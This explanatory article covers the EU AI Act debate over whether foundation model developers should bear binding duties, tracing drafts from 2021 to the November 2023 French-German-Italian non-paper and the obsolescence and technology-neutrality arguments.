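# Should Foundation Models Be Exempt from AI Regulation? The Dispute over the EU AI Act and Yoshua Bengio's Case for Binding Rules

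## Foundation models and a law built around uses

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. One of the issues negotiators found hardest to settle was what to require of companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which other firms build their products. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the law impose no binding duties on these companies for the models themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among those who objected.

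In most fields, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, each draft an amended version. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to agree on a single text, which Parliament and Council must both approve before it becomes law. The trilogue on the AI Act opened in June 2023 and was still running when the three governments made their proposal.

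Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep neural networks, which foundation models are built on. Since 2023 he has publicly argued that governments should impose legally binding rules on the developers of the most capable models.

### How a foundation model comes about

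The term "foundation model" comes from Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) used it for any model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. These two stages are called pretraining and adaptation.

In pretraining, the developer gathers a very large body of text (or images, or computer code) and sets the model an exercise that needs no human labelling, because the data already contains the right answers. One such exercise hides a word in a sentence and has the model guess it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned this way. The GPT models of the American company OpenAI learn by guessing the next word from the words before it. After each round of guesses, the training program compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal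 numbers that determine its output, to bring its guesses closer to the right answer. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Because nobody has to pay for labels, the training data can grow very large.

A model that learns to predict words well across a broad enough body of text also develops other abilities. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of chess. OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-4 the game, but the model could play it, though badly, probably because its training data contained descriptions of games. Such abilities are one reason a developer cannot list all of a model's uses in advance.

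Adaptation fits the general model to a particular task. A company can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from that task. Or it can leave the parameters alone and write a prompt that describes the task in plain words. Bommasani and colleagues recount that prompting worked with GPT-3, though nobody had trained the model for it or expected it to work.

A single model can underlie many products, so an improvement or a defect in it can reach all of them. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey both this dependence and the fact that the model is unfinished until somebody adapts it. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished. The EU later adopted almost the same term in the final Act, "general-purpose AI model".

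The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI systems, and a model is only one component of a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines a GPT model with an interface and various controls.

### From the model to the job applicant

*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 opinion piece, put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. Few companies therefore train a large foundation model themselves, and most firms that want to use the technology build on somebody else's. The example below adds a few details to the piece's hypothetical chain from GPT-4 to a job opening at a city hall.

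OpenAI trains GPT-4 and sells access to it. A software firm buys access and builds a recruitment tool that reads applications and ranks the candidates. The firm may fine-tune the model on past applications or only write a careful prompt, but either way it adds the forms, the scoring and the user interface. A city buys the tool and uses it to fill a post, and the applicants deal only with the city.

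OpenAI is the provider of the model because it developed the model and put it on the market. The software firm and the city are downstream companies in this dispute (a city is not a company, but any employer would be in the same position). The draft used slightly different terms. Under the draft, the software firm was also a provider, because it puts its own system on the market, and the city was a "user". The draft had no term for the applicant.

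Suppose the tool ranks women too low for technical posts. The fault may lie in the text on which OpenAI trained the model. Boine and Rolnick cite research in which ChatGPT made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman when translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. The fault could just as well lie in the past applications that the software firm used for fine-tuning, or in the way the city's staff read the scores. No one in the chain sees all of these steps. The city has probably never examined how the tool works, the software firm does not have GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may not know that the tool exists.

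### The draft of April 2021

The Commission modelled its draft on EU product-safety law. In that system, a manufacturer states what a product is for, the law sets requirements for that use, and the manufacturer shows that the product meets them before selling it. Boine and Rolnick illustrate this with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to drain or reinforce ground. A geotextile for roads must meet one European standard and a geotextile for dams another, even if the fabric is the same.

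For AI, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses into four levels of risk. At the top are uses with unacceptable risk, which the draft prohibited; social scoring by public authorities is an example. High-risk uses were legal, but only under strict conditions. They covered safety components in products such as machinery or medical devices, and also a list of sensitive uses in an annex: credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, the dispatch of ambulances, and recruitment. Limited risk meant a duty of openness, so that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a manipulated video. Everything else counted as minimal risk and carried no new duties. (The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the legal text, counts only three classes, because it runs the last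 two together.)

The Commission chose this design to keep the law proportionate, placing burdens on companies only where a system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

A system's risk class depends largely on its "intended purpose". The draft defined this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same ranking software could therefore be high-risk if its maker sells it for sorting job applications, but minimal-risk if sold for sorting holiday photographs.

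For the recruitment tool, the scheme works quite smoothly. The software firm states that the tool is for ranking applicants, which makes it high-risk. The firm must then run a risk management process, check its data for bias and gaps, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the tool accurate enough for its purpose. Before the sale, it carries out a conformity assessment, which for a tool like this is an internal check. It also signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark, which is also found on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. The city has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, feed in relevant data, monitor how the tool performs, keep the logs it controls, and stop using the tool and tell the firm if something goes seriously wrong.

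### A model with no single purpose

GPT-4 is harder to classify. Its provider offers it for writing, translating, programming and other tasks. It is not a prohibited practice or a safety component, and the annex of high-risk uses lists uses, not models. A chatbot built on GPT-4 would have to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but that duty applies only to the chatbot. GPT-4 therefore falls into the minimal-risk class by default, which fits poorly with a model that may soon be used to rank job applicants. *A law for foundation models* goes further and describes such models as "digital plasticine" that falls outside the draft's scope. On either reading, the provider has no obligations for the model itself.

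The Commission could not simply have added foundation models to the high-risk list, because the high-risk requirements also depend on a system's intended purpose. Under the draft, providers had to test a system against measures and thresholds appropriate to that purpose, and its accuracy had to be appropriate to it as well. The training data had to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider meant the system to be used. A provider who does not know whether the model will rank applicants in Lisbon or summarise medical notes in Helsinki cannot tell what these requirements would mean.

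Boine and Rolnick return to the geotextile example to make this point. A fabric manufacturer can meet both the road standard and the dam standard because the fabric has a limited number of known uses. The provider of a general model faces too many possible uses, and would need different data and methods for each from the start, which defeats the point of having a general model. In their view, the draft assumed that a system's purpose is decided before the system is built, but a foundation model exists before its purposes are chosen.

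According to *A law for foundation models*, a product-safety approach looked reasonable when the Commission prepared the text in 2019 and 2020, because foundation models were then a niche. Boine and Rolnick are more critical and point out that GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ten months before the draft.

One technical annex of the draft did require the maker of a high-risk system to describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how it had used them. So the software firm would have had to document its reliance on GPT-4 and be responsible for the finished tool, while OpenAI would have had no matching duty as the model's provider.

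Lawmakers could respond to this misfit by keeping the law about uses and accepting that models lie outside it, or by adding separate duties that apply to models whatever their purpose. The better choice depends partly on what each company in the chain can do.

### What each company in the chain can do

Some tasks suit the provider of the model because nobody else has the necessary access. The provider can test the model broadly before release, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful or faulty output from it. It cannot test for uses it doesn't know about, but when it finds a defect it can fix the model itself, so that customers don't each have to make the same repair. It can document the model, because only the provider knows what went into the training data and which weaknesses turned up during development. It can guard the parameters against theft,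 since anyone who copies them has the model. It can also collect incident reports from many customers and notice a common cause behind failures that may look like one-offs to each of them. A provider that publishes its parameters gives up part of this control, because copies of the model then run on other people's machines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models lists all four tasks among the duties in the final Act, some of them only for the most capable models.

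Other tasks can only happen downstream. The software firm decides to use the model to rank job applicants, so only the firm can test it for that use, with applications like those it will process. The city decides how much a score counts, who reviews it, and whether that person has the time and authority to overrule it. Much can go wrong at this last step even when the software works as designed. Boine and Rolnick cite COMPAS, an American statistical tool (not a foundation model) that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. The score described how often people with similar records reoffend, but some judges and probation officers took it as a prediction about the individual defendant, a mistake that tests at the developer would not have caught.

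The draft also gave downstream companies tasks they could hardly carry out. The software firm would have needed to see GPT-4's training data to show that the data suited the applicants in question. An employer that adapted a general model itself, without the software firm, would have been in an even worse position. Boine and Rolnick expected organisations in such cases to ignore the requirements, keep general models out of high-risk work, or try to comply by obtaining the data and fine-tuning the model. They thought the last option unlikely for the schools, courts and local administrations that make up much of the high-risk list, given their limited resources.

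### Binding rules, codes of conduct and codes of practice

Three instruments recur throughout the dispute, and two of them have confusingly similar names.

Binding rules are duties set out in law, with a public authority to check compliance and penalties for breaches. They don't have to require an inspection before every sale. As the recruitment tool shows, the Commission's draft let most makers of high-risk systems assess themselves. The duties were still binding because authorities could later demand the documentation, order corrections and impose fines.

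Codes of conduct were voluntary in the European Commission's 2021 draft. The Commission wanted them to encourage providers of systems outside the high-risk class to apply the high-risk requirements, and it let providers write the codes themselves. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions.

The code of practice in the final Act works differently. Providers of general-purpose models can choose whether to sign it, but the duties it spells out are binding either way. A provider can follow the code to show that it meets its legal obligations. According to the European Commission, a provider that doesn't follow the code must show compliance by other means, and the Commission assesses whether those are adequate.

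## 2021 to mid-2023: the first exemptions and the argument that the law would be outdated on arrival

The Commission's draft of April 2021 gave model providers no duties for their models. This exemption was more or less accidental, because a model without an intended purpose fitted none of the higher risk classes. The Council made the exemption explicit in late 2021, then reversed its position in 2022. In June 2023 Parliament went further and wrote duties for foundation models themselves. Over the same period, critics argued that a law without such duties would be outdated by the time it applied.

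### The exemption of November 2021

The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021. Its partial compromise of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". This was the Council's term at the time for roughly what Stanford had just named foundation models. Under the article, such systems had no intended purpose, so selling one or putting it into service would trigger none of the Act's requirements.

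Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, an explanatory paragraph at the head of an EU law. The recital lists typical functions, such as recognising speech, generating video, answering questions and translating, and states that such a system should not "as such" trigger any obligations. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* read the text as excluding all general purpose AI systems, but the words "as such" limited the exclusion to the general system itself. According to a progress report that the Council of the EU (2021) issued a week earlier, any operator who specified a purpose for the system and marketed it for that purpose would count as a provider.

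A recruitment tool built on GPT-4 would still have been high-risk, and the software firm would have had all the provider's duties. The progress report justifies this on the grounds that the developer of a general system may have little or no influence over whether the company that builds it into a product complies with the law. That is true, but the software firm also has no influence over how OpenAI trained the model.

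### Early warnings

Science|Business' *New type of powerful artificial intelligence could make EU's new law obsolete*, a news article from about the same time, contains the first known use of "obsolete" in this dispute. It opens with the claim that the legislation would "rapidly become obsolete" as companies deployed foundation models in unexpected ways. Much of the article relies on the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that was then lobbying in Brussels for foundation models to count as high-risk from the outset.

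Jared Brown, the institute's policy director for the US and international affairs, said a loophole in the Slovenian text would let developers stay outside the Act by declaring no purpose. He also objected that the text moved the burden from large American and Chinese companies to the European start-ups that build on their models. His colleague Mark Brakel expected that lawmakers would have to keep reopening the law to ban or regulate new uses after they had appeared.

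To show how a defect can spread, the article cites a Stanford experiment with GPT-3. Researchers gave the model the opening of a joke about two Muslims walking into a place, and about two-thirds of its completions were violent. Completions for Christians, Jews and other groups were far less likely to be offensive. A company that built a teaching aid on GPT-3 could inherit this bias without knowing it.

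Percy Liang, a computer scientist at the Stanford centre that studies foundation models, shared the worry about bias but supported the Commission's approach. He thought it far easier to judge a particular self-driving system than a foundation model in the abstract, and pointed out that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate these models. The EU could start by regulating applications and change the law as the field matured. But he also said that infrastructure is very hard to change once people have built it, which is a reason not to wait too long.

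On 21 March 2022 two committees of the European Parliament heard similar warnings at a hearing (Science|Business, 2022). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, told members that the draft was not future-proof. He asked them to imagine that Airbus buys an engine from another company and has to install it in its aeroplanes without being allowed to look inside it or learn how it works. If an engine fault brought down a plane, Airbus alone would be liable.

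The example combines two complaints, that the downstream company lacks information and that it carries all the responsibility. Aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, which is close to what Tegmark wanted for models. The comparison is weaker on testing, because an engine has one job and certifiers know what to test, while a general model can do many jobs that nobody has listed.

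Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued on more practical grounds that regulators should assess properties such as accuracy and fairness "at the source". He meant at the large vendor that has the data and design information, instead of at many smaller European companies that have neither. He said many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling".

Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, proposed closing the gap within the Act's existing design. EU law already allows lawmakers to consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product. If providers were responsible for foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, a model could come under the Act without a new category.

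### The Council brings general models in

France took over the presidency in January 2022. In May it deleted Article 52a and proposed three new articles, 4a to 4c, on general purpose AI. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes them as covering systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and giving their providers some of the duties in the value chain. The recital in Council of the EU (2022) justifies this by "a fair sharing of responsibilities", and under it, model providers should also help the final provider comply.

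TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* later described the French text as regulating foundation models regardless of how companies use them. That overstates it, because the new duties still depended on a possible high-risk use. It is nevertheless striking that this text came from a French presidency, eighteen months before France argued against binding duties for models. (A presidency drafts for all member states, so its texts do not necessarily show what its own government wants.)

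The Czech presidency completed the work in the second half of 2022, and member states' ambassadors backed the result unanimously on 18 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Ministers adopted the text as the Council's negotiating position, or "general approach", on 6 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including quality of service requirements*. The text already covered general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot cannot be the reason the Council brought such systems into the Act.

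The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) solved the problem of the missing purpose much as Muller had suggested. For general systems, it defined "intended purpose" as possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one. A provider whose system might be used this way would have to meet the high-risk requirements, assess its own compliance, keep technical documentation for ten years, and give downstream providers the information they needed, with protection for trade secrets. These obligations applied even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model, and regardless of whether the customer fine-tuned it afterwards.

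However, none of these requirements would apply until the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a more detailed set of rules under a law already in force. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act's entry into force to adopt it, and would first have to consult and assess the impact. According to the Council's summary, this procedure would leave the member states the final say. The Council's December 2022 agreement therefore committed to duties for general models but left their content to be decided later.

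Article 4c also exempted providers from these duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was not justified if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. Providers also had to act against any misuse they learned of. The provider of a widely sold chatbot would have found these conditions hard to meet, but an authority would have had to prove that the provider had reason to expect misuse.

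### The AI Now brief and the lobbying of spring 2023

ChatGPT did bring more attention to the debate. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and both sides tried to influence it.

In April 2023 a group led by researchers from several organisations, including the Distributed AI Research Institute and the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, published a policy brief against exempting the developers of general models. According to the Mozilla Foundation, whose Maximilian Gahntz was one of the lead authors, another 57 people and institutions signed it. Its central claim is that general models carry risks of their own that downstream companies cannot effectively reduce. TIME's article gives the example of a developer that could violate people's privacy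 by collecting training data, before anyone builds a product.

The brief therefore concludes that the law has to apply throughout a model's life, including development, because otherwise a developer could profit from distant applications without any responsibility for them. It also opposes exclusions like the one in Article 4c, arguing that a standard legal disclaimer should not shift responsibility to companies that lack the resources or access to handle it. It recommends a broad definition that covers more than chatbots and language models, and names the Council's as a good example. It also warns against fixing narrow tests in law, because researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate such models and a fixed test could become a box-ticking exercise.

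The companies took the opposite view. *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes a Google document from the summer of 2022, obtained by the Corporate Europe Observatory, a transparency group. In it, Google called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral" and therefore not high-risk in themselves. Microsoft and its co-signatories argued in a 2022 industry letter that providers cannot predict every product that others will build on their software. This is correct, and it is a reason not to make providers test for every possible use, but it doesn't justify exempting them from duties they can meet without knowing the use, such as documenting the training data.

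### Article 28b

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the procedural summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 28b created duties for the provider of any foundation model. Parliament defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In the text of the European Parliament, the provider had to do the following before putting the model on the market:

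- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
- use only datasets that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- design the model for appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity, and assess these by testing and evaluation;
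- reduce energy use and waste once the relevant standards existed, and build in ways to measure consumption;
- write technical documentation and instructions that downstream providers could use for their own compliance, and keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) also had to meet the Act's transparency rules, train the models with adequate safeguards against illegal content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

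Unlike the Council's text, Article 28b imposed duties that applied directly, without an implementing act, and did not depend on any high-risk use. Providers could not avoid them with a disclaimer or an open-source licence, and they applied equally to small models and GPT-4. However, much of the article depended on how "appropriate" was interpreted, and Liang's point that nobody knew how to evaluate foundation models had some force against a duty to make them suitably interpretable. Parliament responded by referring to the state of the art and to later standards and benchmarks. The article named independent experts as one way to carry out the checks, but did not require outside approval before release.

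Parliament also dealt with the Airbus problem. If a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider would have to supply the documentation, technical access or other help needed for compliance. Article 28a also protected small companies and start-ups from unfair contract terms imposed by suppliers of high-risk components.

### The obsolescence argument

The critics' statements from 2021 to 2023 add up to an argument with three premises:

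1. Capability and risk are concentrating in general models.
2. A law based on uses reaches these models late or not at all.
3. EU law is slow to amend.
4. Therefore an AI law that leaves out general models is outdated when it takes effect.

Several people contributed to the argument that a law exempting these models would be outdated on arrival. Brown and Russell argued that flaws at the source spread to many products, and Brakel argued that lawmakers would always be catching up. Tegmark concluded that such a law would be "not future-proof", and Science|Business used its own word, "obsolete", to summarize the critics' case. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, told Perrigo that general models did not fit risk classes based on use. Bengio's connection with this wording is less clear. TIME's article of November 2023, the month of the open letters against an exemption, reports that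 he and the AI researcher Gary Marcus had "expressed concern" about weaker rules for foundation models, but it does not attribute the claim that the law would be outdated to either of them.

In 2021 it was still unclear whether capability would concentrate in general models. Science|Business reported that some academics doubted these models would become as important as Stanford expected. By November 2023 TIME listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other leading companies as developers of foundation models, so those who had warned that the Act would be outdated were right about capability. They were only partly right about risk. Defects in a shared model do spread to the products built on it, but tools like COMPAS, the American reoffending score, do harm without a foundation model, and a law that regulates uses covers them well. Without duties for foundation models, the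 Act would have had a large gap, but it would not have been entirely obsolete.

Whether a law based on uses reaches models "late or not at all" depends on how lawmakers write it. The Commission's spokesman replied to the critics in Science|Business that once a system counts as high-risk, the underlying technology comes under strict scrutiny too. That is true of the finished product, but under the 2021 draft the company that built the product would have faced the scrutiny, not the model's provider. The Council's 2022 text shows that a law based on uses can put duties on the model's provider if it counts possible uses. Even then, it misses harms unconnected with any high-risk use, such as unlawful data collection. I therefore consider this premise correct for the 2021 draft and the Slovenian text, but only partly correct for the Council's later position.

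Pagallo gives two good examples of how slowly EU law adapts. New payment services such as PayPal soon made the EU's electronic money directive of 2000 outdated, and lawmakers replaced it in 2009. Aviation rules from 2008 led to fragmented national regulation of drones, which the EU corrected in 2018. But part of the AI Act could be changed faster. The Commission could add uses to the high-risk list by a delegated act, which changes an annex without a new law, and its spokesman said the list could be "flexibly updated". The Slovenian text also required the Commission to consider changes to the list every 24 months.

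This faster route does not cover the list of banned practices, which is in the body of the Act. According to an April 2026 note by the Council of the EU (2026), negotiators had agreed to add bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, and wanted to word them narrowly to avoid catching harmless systems. The amendments entered into force in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and the new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Brakel predicted this kind of return to the text. It came only about two years after the Act entered into force, much sooner than the nine or ten years in Pagallo's cases.

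The conclusion about timing is easier to defend than this mixed result might suggest. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, so they would have passed it knowing that the gap already existed.

### The reply from technology neutrality

Opponents of rules for AI models made the same criticism of those rules, arguing that a law which names a technology becomes outdated faster than one that doesn't. Lawmakers cannot predict which techniques will matter in ten years, and to write duties for a particular technology they have to define it as it exists when they draft the law. Once developers move on, the law covers the wrong things until lawmakers pass another amendment, which is slow. A rule about a use avoids this problem. For example, a rule on recruitment software applies whether a language model or an older statistical program ranks the applicants, and an applicant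 who is wrongly rejected suffers the same harm in either case.

This is the principle of technology neutrality, which the EU has followed in much of its digital legislation since the late 1990s. Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, traces its use in EU telecommunications law to a 2002 directive that treated competing networks alike, and finds that neutrality was largely why those rules adapted to technical change. Emissions trading is another example, since the law limits carbon emissions and lets companies choose how to cut them. Supporters also value the principle because it stops governments from favoring particular technologies.

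The Commission had described its 2021 definition of AI as "technology neutral and future proof". Business groups then used the principle to argue against rules for general models. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected to the Council's position, arguing that broad regulation of general purpose AI defies the Act's risk-based logic. France, Germany and Italy made the same argument in November 2023.

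Pagallo provides the most developed academic version of this argument. In his view, legislators abandoned neutrality and added too many definitions. The final Act separately defines a general-purpose model, a general-purpose system, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, and it sets a threshold based on training compute. He calls the result a "legal monster" and expects frequent revisions. The drafting history gives him some support, since the vocabulary changed twice before the law was in force. The Council wrote about general purpose AI systems, Parliament used the term "foundation model" 62 times in its amendments, and the final Act replaced that term with "general-purpose AI model".

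Ojanen comes to the opposite conclusion. He examined nine policy documents on the Act, from EU institutions, governments, industry and civil society, and concluded that the Act would have been "severely outdated" without specific rules for general-purpose models. He concedes that these rules partly violate neutrality, but argues that a law's lifespan depends on whether its provisions widen or narrow its reach as technology changes, and that the model rules widened it. This is a legal judgement about texts rather than a measurement of how the law has performed, but he identifies a real weakness in the reply. People use "future-proof" to mean either that a law continues to cover new technology or that it leaves new technology room to develop. Exempting models may give them room to develop but stop the law from covering new technology.

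The 2021 draft appeared to favour no technique, but its reliance on a system's intended purpose suited what Liang described as traditional AI. In that approach, a developer who wants to diagnose chest X-rays gathers data and builds a model for that task alone.

### What each argument needs

Both sides rely on the fact that EU law changes slowly. Pagallo's examples of e-money and drones support the critics of an exemption as much as they support him. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to be stuck with a law that leaves out an important technology or one that defines it badly.

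The obsolescence argument holds only if some serious harms arise in the model itself or can be fixed only by its provider, and contracts with downstream companies are not enough to deal with them. The examples of biased output and unlawfully collected data make this plausible. The argument also requires a definition of general models that stays current for longer than the period between amendments. If the definition becomes outdated within two or three years, the model rules will have the same defect they were meant to correct in the law.

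The neutrality argument works if the list of uses covers the harms that matter, the Commission can extend the list quickly, and downstream companies can meet their duties without legally required help from the model's provider. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, since the software firm in the recruitment example cannot inspect GPT-4's training data, however carefully lawmakers describe the recruitment use. The argument is much stronger against a bad definition of a model than against having any duties for models. Lawmakers can define a model by its generality and capabilities, without naming a technique, and leave the technical details to rules that the Commission can revise.

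Neither argument settles whether the duties must be binding, because a code of conduct can also apply to a model before anyone builds on it, and can be changed faster than an EU law. France, Germany and Italy proposed such a code in November 2023.

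## November 2023: the case for exemption

In October 2023 a compromise on foundation models looked possible. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, was discussing a tiered approach with Parliament, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any binding duties for the models, and the talks stalled.

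### The meeting of 10 November

On 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of technical talks on foundation models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany wanted the planned rules withdrawn, while Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also lists Italy among the objectors. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) attributes the walkout to the Spanish presidency's lack of a clear mandate. These accounts are compatible, because a presidency negotiates for all member states and can't promise much if the largest ones reject its position.

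Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that as he left the room he would have given the Act a 10% chance at most. By the following Wednesday he was back to 50-50. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the elections of June 2024 would then bring in a new Parliament and Commission. With so little time left, a few large states could endanger the whole law by not agreeing.

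On Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It was a "non-paper", EU jargon for a discussion document without official status, but it mattered because of who backed it. To pass a law, the Council needs the support of states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half. Formally, they would have needed a fourth state to block the Act. Table.Media expected that the Council would now have no majority for statutory rules on foundation models. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war".

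### How the proposal would have worked

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposes that the Act regulate general-purpose AI systems but leave the models inside them to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". As Meyer explained, the Act would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

Under the proposal, the developer of each foundation model would publish a model card, a document that describes how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. According to the governments, developers already include details such as the number of parameters, the intended use and possible limitations, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming (adversarial testing) for security. A European "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report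 a developer that broke the code of conduct, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

The EU would impose no sanctions at first. It would watch how the codes worked for a set period, whose length the governments did not specify. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and did not correct the breaches, the EU "could" set up a system of sanctions after analysing the failures and assessing the impact.

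Suppose OpenAI's card for GPT-4 left out a test that had shown bias against women. The software firm that builds the recruitment tool would have to notice the omission, which is difficult for a company that cannot see inside the model. It could then report OpenAI, and the authority would publish the suspicion. If OpenAI did nothing, it would suffer bad publicity, while the software firm would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider. A fine would require repeated breaches, an impact assessment and probably an amendment to the Act, so it would come years later, if at all. If OpenAI instead published the bad result and sold the model unchanged, it would probably not face even these later sanctions, because the governments tied them to breaches of transparency.

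It is not clear what "mandatory" means here. The governments wrote that defining and publishing the model cards was the mandatory element. But they also opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted to follow Article 69 of the draft Act, under which codes of conduct were voluntary. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* described the rules as voluntary but binding on companies that signed up. On that reading, a provider that never signed would have no obligations under the rules. The text could also mean that the Act would require every provider to publish a card and leave the details to the code. This duty would be small but binding, with no penalty at first.

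The governments also rejected a "two-tier approach" to foundation models, without giving a reason. This ruled out the compromise Spain had been working on.

### Regulating uses instead of the technology

The governments' main reason was that the risks of AI lie in its applications. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that "we need to regulate the applications and not the technology" if Europe wanted to compete at the top (*Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, 2023).

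There is a good case for this, because how much an error matters depends on how the output is used. A model that confuses two names does no harm in a birthday poem but could do serious harm in a patient's file. An authority that oversees medical software can decide how many such errors are tolerable, because it knows what doctors use the software for. An authority that oversees models has no particular use to judge by, so it must either set a standard strict enough for the most dangerous use, which burdens all the harmless ones, or set one so low that it protects nobody. Rules on uses also apply no matter who trained the model or in which country. The Commission had designed its 2021 draft around uses for much the same reason, so the three governments could fairly claim to be defending the original design.

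They also argued that lawmakers should not write untested norms into law. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, described the field to Reuters as a "technological and legal terrain that has not yet been defined". This objection applied to parts of Parliament's Article 28b, for example its requirement of "appropriate" interpretability. If nobody can test whether a company has met a duty, the duty either has no effect or means whatever the authority decides, and neither gives companies the legal certainty the governments wanted. Model cards already existed, and an observation period would show which failures happened before anyone wrote rules against them.

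This is probably the governments' strongest argument, but it applies to some duties more than others. The draft Act already required technical documentation from the makers of high-risk systems, so a similar duty for model providers would have been familiar. The industry practice the governments wanted to build on was also weak. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* cites a Stanford study which found that providers largely did not comply with the requirements in Parliament's text and rarely disclosed enough about their models' data, computing power and deployment. Downstream companies need much of this information.

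The governments' last argument concerned the Hiroshima process, in which the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had drawn up principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. France, Germany and Italy are members, as is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. A European code that follows the same principles could reach those developers without making them follow two sets of rules. But a voluntary code does not prevent G7 members from passing stricter laws, which could turn the same principles into legal duties.

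### The letter by Cédric O and Yann LeCun

Companies had made much the same case since the summer. The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* describes an op-ed by Cédric O, a former French digital minister, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, that appeared in the Financial Times, Les Echos, Handelsblatt and other outlets. More than 150 researchers, entrepreneurs and business leaders signed it. The op-ed appears to be the open letter of 30 June 2023, which LeCun signed and O organised with René Obermann, the chair of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a venture capitalist.

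The letter appeared about two weeks after Parliament adopted Article 28b. OODA Loop's *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe, executives say* quotes O as saying that the letter's main target was Parliament's version, because Parliament had moved from a risk-based approach to a technology-based one. The signatories warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks for companies that develop or use foundation models, and of damage to Europe's competitiveness.

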